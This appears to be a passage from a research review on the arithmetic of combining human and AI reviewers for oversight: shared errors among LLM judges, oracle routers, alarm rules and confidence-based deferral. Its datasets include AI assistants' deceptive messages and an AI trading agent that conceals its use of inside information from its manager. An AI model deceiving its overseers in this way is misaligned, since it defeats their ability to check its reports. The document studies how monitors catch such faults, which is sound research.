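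Small changes that make a familiar-looking case unusual can also mislead a model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment that added red herrings to problems from a graduate economics exam. The red herrings hurt performance most on the problems that models had rated as easy. The ratings also predicted accuracy poorly in general (the correlation between rated difficulty and accuracy was only −0.185). A reviewer that relied on such ratings would be least careful on the problems where misleading details do the most harm.

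Accuracy on one kind of material is also a weak predictor of accuracy on another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On average, the models were right 92% of the time on a general benchmark and 71% of the time on a set of safety comparisons. The safety material may be less familiar to them, or its human labels may be more open to dispute.

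### What a second or tenth model adds

A designer could use one model to correct another if they erred on different questions. Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, but a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

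This overlap limits how much accuracy models gain by voting. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and each was right on roughly 65% to 72% of the sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 94%. The actual majority was right on 72.0%, practically the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

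Statisticians convert such overlap into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For right-or-wrong verdicts, ρ is the average phi coefficient, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Kohli's judges had an average of 0.39, so nine of them provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

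*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a simple statistical model that helps explain this ceiling. In it, each judge's tendency to err on an item is a weighted sum of a factor common to all judges and noise specific to that judge, and the judge errs when the sum crosses a threshold. Adding judges averages out the individual noise but not the common factor.

Most attempts to remove the overlap have failed. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies. Kohli estimated that human panels had about twice as many effective votes as the models, but the human figure reflects how much people's errors overlap with one another's, not with the models'. The estimate may also be somewhat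 too favorable to people, because the majority of 100 human annotators defined the correct answers.

Larger panels haven't done better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, applied a similar calculation to 32 models on related tasks and found only about two effective votes. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from 30 models. In every trio, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right, but majority voting beat the best member in only 10% of trios, partly because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

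Choosing a panel's members carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower. The new panels had more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the replacements were less redundant than the strong models they displaced.

Average correlation can also hide which errors the models share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that for some pairs of models, especially on factual questions, errors coincided more on bad items than on good ones. Such models would share missed faults more than false alarms, so testing them on mostly sound items would make their errors look more independent than they are on the faults the panel is supposed to catch.

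### Does overlap grow with capability?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes again became more similar as accuracy rose, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Both studies used older models, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found the same pattern in models from 2026. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of answers from the general benchmark.

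| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models with the 5 small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

In both three-judge panels, voting was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average single judge. Judges in the most accurate trio erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The effective number of judges, which measures how much independent information a panel holds, was 1.9 for the six frontier models alone. Adding weak models doubled it, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the trio. A simple majority vote may not extract the independent information a panel holds.

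Nobody has established why the overlap grows. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggested overlapping training text, similar training on human ratings and similar architecture as possible causes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested one possible cause by training small models with reinforcement learning on preference judgments. This slightly reduced the correlation, so that step alone probably doesn't explain the growing overlap.

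Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the overlap. Suppose 4% of the labels in a two-option test are wrong, and two judges each actually err on 4% of items, independently. Both judges will appear to be wrong on nearly 8% of items, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46. Wrong labels account for a larger share of apparent errors when the judges are more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that randomly altering up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges erred so often that a few wrong labels could have little effect. The figure of 0.56 for the strongest models may still be too high.

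Most of this evidence also comes from tests with fixed options, and open-ended work may look different. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice problems in professional work unprompted, which is close to what a reviewer does. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but only 26 were the same, so the weaker model passed 21 tasks that the stronger one failed. Some of the difference may be luck, since a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that both models failed, where a second machine reviewer could not have helped.

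## When two fallible reviewers beat one: the arithmetic of shared errors

To learn whether a human or machine reviewer can help the other, we need more than their individual accuracy rates. We have to mark both against the correct answers, item by item, and count four outcomes: both right, only the human right, only the machine right, and both wrong.

Shi and colleagues did this for their 3,957 items, which came from eight datasets chosen to resemble oversight work. The task in the largest, with 1,227 items, is to judge whether proposed answers to cultural-knowledge questions are true. Other tasks are to judge which of two chatbot replies a user preferred, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive. The rest cover suspicious behaviour by AI agents, factual questions, reasoning puzzles and fairness between groups. In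 all, 416 people recruited online gave 35,613 judgements, some with AI help and some without.

The human answer was the most common answer in each committee of unaided raters, and the machine answer was Sonnet's most common answer over five attempts.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
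| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Choosing the human's answer over the machine's corrects an error on items that only the human gets right and introduces one on items that only the machine gets right. The share of items in the first group is the opportunity, and the share in the second is the risk.

### The most that choosing between them can gain

An oracle router is an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever either reviewer has it. It fails only when both are wrong:

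oracle accuracy = both right + opportunity + risk

For the table, this gives 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%. The machine's own accuracy is "both right" plus the risk, so the oracle beats the machine by exactly the opportunity, 12.7 points. The human's accuracy is "both right" plus the opportunity, so the oracle beats the human by the risk, 15.5 points. Its gain over the better reviewer is the smaller of the two:

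greatest possible gain = min(opportunity, risk)

No method that picks one of the two existing answers can do better, but a method that produces a new answer might, for instance by letting the human see the machine's evidence.

A real router gains less because it makes mistakes in both directions. Its gain over the machine alone is the percentage points of opportunity it hands to the human minus the percentage points of risk. A router that handed over half of the opportunity and a quarter of the risk would gain about 2.5 points (6.4 − 3.9).

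The opportunity also can't exceed the machine's error rate. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected a test of finding backdoors in code because the model was already right 95.8% of the time. Even a perfect human could add only 4.2 points there. The 12.7% therefore describes tasks they chose because machines find them hard, and the opportunity may be smaller in ordinary review work.

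### How much the errors overlap

If human and machine errors were unrelated, the human and the machine would both be wrong on 37.5% × 34.7% = 13.0% of the items. They were both wrong on 22.0%. The excess reduces the opportunity and the risk by 9 points each. With unrelated errors at the same rates, the opportunity would have been 21.7% and the oracle would have reached 87.0%.

The phi coefficient from the previous section puts this excess on a standard scale. If h is the human's error rate and m the machine's,

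phi = (share both wrong − h × m) ÷ √[h(1 − h) × m(1 − m)]

Phi for the table is 0.39. Phi is negative when the reviewers share fewer errors than chance would produce, and it can reach 1 only if their error rates are equal.

Sonnet could be paired with a second model instead of a human. Shi and colleagues compared the two options on the 3,163 items they had kept for testing. Sonnet alone was right on 67.0% of them, Gemini on 64.9% and the human committees on 64.6%. Although Gemini and the humans were almost equally accurate, Gemini's errors were more strongly correlated with Sonnet's (phi of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the humans). The greatest possible gain over Sonnet alone, from an oracle choosing between the two answers, was therefore 7.9 points with Gemini (to 74.9%) and 12.1 points with the humans (to 79.1%).

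The humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On all eight, the humans also correctly answered some questions that both models missed.

### Why a high ceiling can mislead

A reviewer who guesses also creates opportunity. If every item were a yes-or-no question and a coin replaced the human raters, the coin would be right on half of the machine's errors. The opportunity would then be about 17% and the oracle would reach about 83%, higher than with the real raters. The coin's errors would also be uncorrelated with the machine's (a phi of 0). But nothing distinguishes the coin's right answers from its wrong ones, so following it would help only on items where the machine does worse than chance.

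Some of the opportunity in the real data may be of this kind. When raters chose between two chatbot replies, the committees matched the original user's preference on 46.1% of the test pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing, yet the opportunity on that task was 17.0%. The raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation, so they may often have had to guess what the user wanted.

Low overlap is more useful when each reviewer's errors follow a pattern. On the shorter robot tasks, humans correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that humans accepted. Guessing would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. Errors also followed a pattern on the cultural questions, where nearly every item had exactly one true answer out of four. Among the disagreements in which one side was right, humans were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times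 when Sonnet had marked several answers true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one answer true, it was right 133 times and humans 20 times. A designer could probably do without the human here and tell Sonnet to choose one answer.

The table shows how the results vary by task. The accuracies come from Shi and colleagues' test items, and the other columns follow from these and the oracle scores.

| Task (test items) | Human right | Sonnet right | Opportunity | Risk | Greatest possible gain | Phi |
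|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot should act or refuse (511) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 3.5 points | 0.57 |
| Factual questions (240) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 10.0 points | 0.33 |
| Deceptive messages (371) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.8% | 14.6% | 14.6 points | 0.41 |
| Fairness between groups (58) | 37.9% | 84.5% | 6.9% | 53.4% | 6.9 points | −0.06 |

On the fairness questions, human and Sonnet errors were nearly unrelated, but humans were wrong so often that they could correct Sonnet on only 4 of the 58 items. On the robot tasks, humans were the better reviewers, so the possible gain is limited to the human errors that Sonnet can correct. The largest possible gain is on the deceptive messages, where both were right less than half the time, but much of that gain may come from guesswork.

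*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the risk (cases where the human is wrong and the AI is right) was much larger than the opportunity (cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong) on most of its datasets, including factual questions, graduate-level science and reading comprehension. In some datasets the opportunity was only 5 to 14 items. A router for such a task has to find a few human corrections among many more human errors.

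*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned models, working together, with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The models were right on 62.9% and the experts on 41.6%. Both were wrong on 20 pitches, almost exactly the number expected by chance, and phi works out at about 0.03. The oracle's accuracy was 77.5%, close to the 78.0% in Shi and colleagues' data, where errors overlapped far more. The experts' low accuracy cancelled most of the advantage of unrelated errors. With only 89 pitches, these figures are rather uncertain.

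### Alarm if either objects, or only if both do

Fixed rules for combining two reviewers' judgments avoid the problem of knowing whom to believe, but they make one kind of error more common. Suppose a human reviewer misses 30% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items, while a machine misses 20% and wrongly flags 10%. If either can flag an item and their errors are unrelated, only 6% of faults get through (30% × 20%), but 14.5% of sound items are wrongly flagged (1 − 95% × 90%).

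With overlapping errors, the joint misses increase by phi times the square root in the formula above:

joint misses = 0.30 × 0.20 + phi × √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.80)

At a phi of 0.4, this comes to 13.3%, more than twice the figure for unrelated errors. The next table shows the same calculation for false alarms.

| Rule | Faults missed, phi 0 | Faults missed, phi 0.4 | Sound items flagged, phi 0 | Sound items flagged, phi 0.4 |
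|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Machine alone | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Alarm if either objects | 6.0% | 13.3% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Alarm only if both object | 44.0% | 36.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |

Overlapping errors weaken each rule's main strength. Under the either-alarm rule, the pair misses more faults, but it wastes less effort on false alarms because the reviewers more often flag the same sound items. Under the both-alarm rule, the pair raises more false alarms, but it misses fewer faults because fewer are caught by only one reviewer.

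Suppose 50 of 10,000 items are faulty and phi is 0.4. Under the either-alarm rule, adding the human to the machine catches about 3 more faults and creates about 190 more false alarms. An organisation might accept this if a missed fault could cause a serious accident, but probably not if it would only leave a typing error in a report.

Phi can differ between faulty and sound items, as it did for some pairs of models, so a designer should measure it separately for each type.

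The disagreements between the humans and Sonnet in Shi and colleagues' study show why the same rule won't suit every task. On the shorter robot tasks, if a refusal counts as an alarm, the either-alarm rule would stop 48 more unsafe tasks than Sonnet alone and block 15 more safe ones, which is a good trade if unsafe tasks can injure someone. But compared with the humans alone, it would stop only 2 more unsafe tasks and block 1 more safe one, so Sonnet adds little to the humans here.

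On a set of reports in which an AI trading agent tells its manager whether it used inside information, requiring both reviewers to object works better than letting either one object. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that the humans cleared. It also caught 4 deceptive reports that the humans missed, and the humans caught none that Sonnet missed. Requiring both to object would remove 31 of Sonnet's false alarms but miss 4 deceptions that Sonnet caught. Letting either one object would catch no more deceptions than Sonnet alone.

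### How far apart in accuracy the reviewers can be

Fixed rules treat every objection alike, but software can combine two answers according to each reviewer's confidence and reliability. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how similar in accuracy a human and a machine must be for the combined answer to be more accurate than either one's alone.

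The study used 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and distorted each at four levels of noise. A group of 145 people classified the images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images, each giving a probability for every category. A statistical model then used images with known answers to estimate how reliable each source was and how closely their scores were correlated. It used these estimates to combine each pair of answers into one.

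The researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a human and a machine, 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. These correlations are between underlying scores, whereas phi is calculated from whether answers are right or wrong, so the two aren't comparable. On two-option questions, a phi of 0.41 at Shi and colleagues' accuracy levels would correspond to a score correlation of roughly 0.6.

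In the theory, each reviewer has a signal strength, which is how far the score for the right answer stands above the scores for wrong ones on average, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the human's strength is s, the machine's is t and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the best possible combination has a strength r given by

r² = (s² + t² − 2ρst) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Greater strength always means greater accuracy. For two equally strong reviewers, the formula reduces to r² = 2s² ÷ (1 + ρ), so the more correlated their scores are, the less the second reviewer adds.

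Steyvers and colleagues asked when a human-machine pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. For their predictions, they used correlations of 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. With those values and a human who is right on 75% of two-option questions, their formula gives the following ranges.

| Correlation between human and machine scores | Machine accuracy at which the mixed pair is best |
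|---|---|
| 0 | 63% to 95% |
| 0.33 | 70% to 83% |
| 0.5 | 73% to 78% |

The middle row uses the same human–machine correlation as the researchers' predictions. Two humans would do better than a mixed pair if the machine's accuracy were below 70%, and two machines would do better if it were above 83%. The researchers compared these predictions with 320 combinations of networks, training and image noise, and found the same narrow range in which the mixed pair is best. With AlexNet, the weakest case they mention, the mixed pair did not always beat two humans.

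The formula is more encouraging about complementarity, which requires only that the combination beat the better reviewer alone. If the machine is the better reviewer, adding the human raises r² above t² by (s − ρt)² ÷ (1 − ρ²), which is never negative. A human who is right 75% of the time and a machine that is right 83% of the time could together reach about 85% if their scores correlate at 0.33. At a correlation of 0.5 they would reach about 84%, and that gain may not justify the cost of the human reviewer.

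The weaker reviewer adds nothing only if s equals ρt exactly. When s is less than ρt, more correlation helps, because the weaker reviewer's score is then mostly noise that it shares with the stronger reviewer's score, and the software can subtract this noise from the stronger reviewer's score. This requires knowing precisely how the two scores are related.

Confidence was important to the result. On the noisiest images, the mixed pairs averaged 63.6% when the model used only the chosen categories, and 74.8% when it also had both sides' confidence and could correct for categories that each tended to confuse.

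Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested a simpler method for combining the judgments of people and language models. Neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 models each saw two versions of a study's abstract and picked the one they thought had the real results. The method codes each reviewer's choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the reviewer's confidence and by a weight learned from earlier cases, and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines which abstract is chosen.

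All three models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Adding a human still improved every team of one, two or three models, and pairing a model with a human worked better than pairing it with another model. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a human no longer helped reliably. They had chosen models and test cases with a small gap between people and machines, because a human may add little to a much better machine. The models are several generations old, so the gap on this task has probably widened.

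### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Steyvers and colleagues' method learns from cases with known answers, which are often scarce. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but may have money to run only ten. She can easily see how the model's predictions differ from her own, but she can't easily tell which are closer to the truth.

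Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in this position can safely use the machine. They look for a rule that never does worse than her own forecast, however well the machine performs within the range she thinks possible, and does better in at least one case. The rule may still be less accurate than the machine, because they compare it only with the human alone.

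Under this rule, the human reviewer adjusts her forecast using the residual, which is the part of the machine's forecast that she couldn't have predicted from her own. She adds a small fixed fraction of it to her forecast. If the machine predicts a larger effect than her own forecast would lead her to expect, she raises her estimate a little. This helps only if the residual tends to point towards the truth.

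Shared errors make that hard to know. When her forecasts and the machine's agree closely, both may be tracking the truth or both may be making the same mistakes. For forecasts with normally distributed errors, Byun and Wilder prove that a safe rule of this kind exists if and only if

γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) ÷ Var(φ_H)

Here θ is the true value and φ_H is the human's forecast. The inequality uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

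- γ (gamma) is the largest covariance between her errors and the machine's that she considers possible.
- δ (delta) is the smallest covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth that she considers possible. It is her most pessimistic view of the machine.
- The fraction is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that the truth doesn't explain. It is small for a good forecaster and large for a poor one.

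The right-hand side measures how much the machine is guaranteed to add to what she already knows. If δ is 0.5 and 36% of the variation in her forecasts is error, the right-hand side is 0.18. If the covariance of the errors could then be as high as 0.2, no rule of this kind is safe, and she should keep her own forecast. For a poorer forecaster, with 50% error, the right-hand side is 0.25, so she can safely use the same machine.

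If the errors are unrelated or negatively related, γ is zero or less, and any machine with some guaranteed connection to the truth is safe to use. Otherwise, the machine must be informative enough, or the human inaccurate enough, to make up for the shared errors. Byun and Wilder regard this second case as a step towards automation, because the reason for using the machine is then largely the human's inaccuracy. In their simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the rule beat the human's own forecast only when the human's errors were larger than the machine's.

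None of this applies if she knows exactly how the machine's forecasts relate to the truth. Any new information in them is then useful, as in Steyvers and colleagues' formula, and she can even use a residual that points away from the truth by subtracting it. The scientist with ten experiments can't rule out the bad cases, so she has to give up some of the possible gain.

Byun and Wilder extended the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project. For these decisions, the rule overturns the human's choice only when even a deliberately cautious estimate of the chance of success justifies doing so.

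Human errors were positively correlated with those of GPT-5 models in two datasets, which is the difficult case for combining reviewers. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts. It was 0.216 on 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and a GPT-5 model predicted the size of effects.

The first figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters are. If two forecasters independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points, even if both reasoned well. Chance in the events therefore makes forecasting errors correlate. A reviewer who checks whether a sentence is true doesn't face this kind of chance, so the figure of 0.963 shouldn't be carried over to fact-checking.

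Byun and Wilder also tried to reduce the overlap by changing the prompt, for example by asking the model to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. On the survey experiments, the contrarian prompt lowered it from 0.216 to −0.338.

Compared with the ordinary prompt, the contrarian prompt raised the model's own mean squared error on those experiments from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but lowered the error of the combined forecast from 0.00510 to 0.00490. A designer who chose the prompt by the model's own accuracy would have rejected the one that improved the human forecasts most. The improvement was small, though, since the human forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524 after recalibration, only about 6% higher than the best combined forecast.

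## Dividing cases between human and machine by confidence

In routing, the machine usually judges every case first, and people take over those where its confidence is low. Only those cases need human work, unlike under Byun and Wilder's rule, which requires a human forecast for every case. An organisation can therefore use routing on far more material than its staff could read.

### Setting a threshold

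A designer starts with cases that have known answers and that the machine did not see in training. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Run the machine on these cases and record a confidence figure for each verdict, such as the share of repeated runs that agree.
2. Calibrate the figures on one part of the cases by comparing them with how often the verdicts were right.
3. Have people judge the same part unaided, try every cut-off, and keep the one that gives the highest combined accuracy.
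4. Check that cut-off on the remaining cases, which played no part in choosing it.
5. In live use, accept the machine's verdict above the cut-off and send everything else to people.

The fourth step guards against choosing a cut-off that scored well by chance. Among a hundred cut-offs, one will happen to fit the quirks of a particular sample, and its score on that sample will be too high.

Two common calibration methods are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to accuracy, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Both keep cases in the same order of confidence, though isotonic regression can create ties. With one machine and one threshold, calibration therefore can't improve the choice of which cases to send to a person. It becomes necessary when a router compares the machine's confidence with a person's, because 80% confidence must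 then mean the same accuracy for both.

The benefit of any threshold follows from three numbers:

gain over the machine = share of cases sent × (human accuracy on them − machine accuracy on them)

People who are less accurate than the machine overall can still help if they are more accurate on the cases they receive, because their accuracy on the cases the machine decides doesn't affect the combined result.

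### Learning to defer

A threshold on the machine's confidence doesn't account for how well people would do on each case. Suppose a well-calibrated machine is 70% confident in its answers to two questions, one about fairness between groups and one about whether a household robot should refuse a task. In Shi and colleagues' test data, unaided committees were right on 37.9% of the fairness questions and 84.7% of the robot questions. The machine should probably keep the fairness question and hand over the robot question, but a single threshold would assign both to the machine or both to people.

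Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the router on human performance as well, and called this learning to defer. The router and the machine together minimise the expected value of

(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(y, h(x)) + r(x) × ℓ(y, m) + c × r(x)

Here x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the machine's answer and m the human's. The router's decision r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if it doesn't. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and c is the cost of using a person. If ℓ is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best router sends a case to the human when

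P(human right | x) > P(machine right | x) + c

If people were equally reliable on every case, the left-hand side would be constant and the rule would reduce to a threshold on the machine's confidence. Learning to defer can improve on a threshold only to the extent that human reliability varies from case to case in a way the router can predict.

The objective also changes what the machine learns, because it does not penalize the machine's mistakes on cases that go to people. A small model trained this way can therefore specialize in cases that people find hard. A designer who rents a finished language model does not have this option, because they can train only the router.

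Minimising this objective directly is difficult because r(x) jumps between 0 and 1, while training a neural network works by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this for classification by treating "defer" as one more answer the machine can give. For each training case, the machine minimises

−log p(y | x) − 1[m = y] × log p(defer | x)

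The first term rewards giving probability to the right answer. The second rewards giving probability to deferral, but only on cases the human got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best possible division of cases.

The training data must contain a human answer and a correct answer for each case, which is expensive. The method also assumes that people will answer deferred cases as they answered the training cases.

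### What calibrated confidence leaves open

It would take much less work to calibrate the human and the machine separately, perhaps on different cases, and then follow whichever is more confident. But Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any rule of this sort can be less accurate than either the human or the machine alone.

A machine judges 100 yes-or-no cases. It is 80% confident on half of them and 60% confident on the rest, and it is perfectly calibrated. Two human teams judge the same cases. Both say they are 70% confident on every case and are right on 70 of the 100, so they are calibrated too. The router follows the machine on the cases where the machine is 80% confident and the human team on the rest.

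| Cases | Machine right | Team A right | Team B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with machine confidence of 80% | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| 50 with machine confidence of 60% | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| All 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Routing by confidence | – | 85 | 65 |

Routing is right on 85 cases with Team A but only 65 with Team B, fewer than the human or the machine gets right alone. The confidence figures are the same for both teams, so the router can't use them to distinguish one team from the other.

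The theorem applies to decisions with two possible outcomes, scored by the share of right answers, when each party's probabilities are calibrated. It covers every deterministic rule that uses only those probabilities. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the less accurate party under some possible relationship between the two. One safe exception is to let one party overrule the other only when it is completely certain, since a calibrated party is never wrong when completely certain. Choosing between the two by coin toss also avoids doing worse than the less accurate party, but its expected accuracy is the average of theirs, so it can never beat the better one.

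The designer lacks joint data, meaning cases where the human's answer, the machine's answer and the truth are all known. A few dozen low-confidence cases would be enough to distinguish Team A from Team B, but real differences are smaller. It takes a couple of hundred cases or more to show reliably that people are right 71% of the time on cases where a machine is right 60% of the time.

### A gain on fact-checking

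Jain and colleagues had such joint data for all 1,918 of their sentences. In their first experiment, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without assistance, and the analysis used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. A separate group of trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. At the chosen confidence threshold of 0.62, people handled 280 sentences and the machine handled the other 1,638. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

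| | Machine right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 sentences above the threshold | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) |
| 280 sentences at or below it | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| All 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

With routing, the machine contributes 1,513 correct answers and people contribute 200, for a total of 1,713, or 89.3%. People received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the machine on them, so the formula gives the same result, a gain of about 1.6 points.

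The machine was 32 points less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than on the others, while people were only 11 points less accurate, so the machine's ten-point lead reversed. Routing worked here because the machine was less confident about the sentences it was more likely to get wrong, and people made fewer errors on those sentences.

The gain was statistically significant, and it didn't depend on one particular threshold, since using any threshold in a range below 0.74 also beat the machine. Jain and colleagues skipped the fourth step of the procedure, but in a later round with more practised raters the same threshold gave 90.3%. This confirms the result with new human judgements on the same sentences.

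The gain also depended on having several people rate each sentence. In another round, unassisted raters working individually were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. One such rater per sentence would have raised overall accuracy by about 1 point instead of 1.6. At the raters' average pace of 25 sentences an hour, 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional right answer, and possibly more because hard sentences may take longer than average. Rating the whole set in the same way would have taken about 420 hours and produced a less accurate result than the machine alone.

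### Smaller gains on a wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tried to repeat this success on nine sets of questions, including factual search, graduate-level science, long reading passages and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. The machine was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three to five people also answered each question. They could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their answers may have been less independent of the machine's than they appear.

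The researchers dropped one factual set because the machine was already right on 98.3% of it. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds for each type of task, and tested the resulting rules on the other 952. One rule sent a question to people if the machine's confidence fell below a single threshold. Another did so only if the machine's confidence was low and the people's was high. A third began with the single threshold but kept the machine's answer whenever the machine was more confident than the people.

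The machine alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of four right answers, three on factual search questions and one on graduate-level science. People were right and the machine wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router could have reached about 78%.

The researchers estimated the study's statistical power at 5.4%. Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. A test at the usual 5% level comes out significant 5% of the time when there is no effect, so this study could hardly have distinguished a gain of 0.4 points from no gain. The researchers had planned for at least 1,500 questions, assuming the gain would be similar to Jain and colleagues', but only 952 were left for testing. The study found no clear gain from routing, but with so little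 power, it doesn't show that routing fails on these tasks.

Shi and colleagues tested routing more broadly, in 260 configurations that combined their eight datasets with four measures of machine confidence, several ways of calibrating those measures, and four pairings of people with Sonnet or Gemini. People had AI assistance in half of the configurations. For each configuration, the researchers chose the routing rule that did best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it would on new items. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two reviewers alone.

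This average compares routing with the better reviewer on each dataset, which is a demanding standard because the better reviewer changes from one dataset to the next. On the robot tasks, routing between Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy from Sonnet's 78.3% to 79.3%, but people alone were right on 84.7%, so the pairing counts as a loss of 5.4 points. A designer who knew in advance that people were better at this task would have given it to them. Over all test items together, the same pairing is slightly more accurate than either Sonnet or people alone.

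| | Jain and colleagues | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Shi and colleagues, Sonnet with unaided people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| Machine alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Best routing rule | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |

The studies differ less on this comparison than their conclusions suggest. The clearest success is a gain of 1.6 points. Shi and colleagues found a gain of roughly 1 point, which is also statistically significant, although a perfect router would have gained 12.1 points.

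### Why routing worked in one place and hardly at all in others

In the fact-checking study, people trailed the machine by 7 points overall but did better than it on the low-confidence sentences. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people trailed by 19 points. The researchers selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of most sets. On the 122 of these in the test portion, the machine's accuracy fell to 37.7% and the human majority's fell to 35.2%. The machine was weak on the questions where its confidence was low, but people were no better on them, so giving them all to people would have lowered accuracy slightly.

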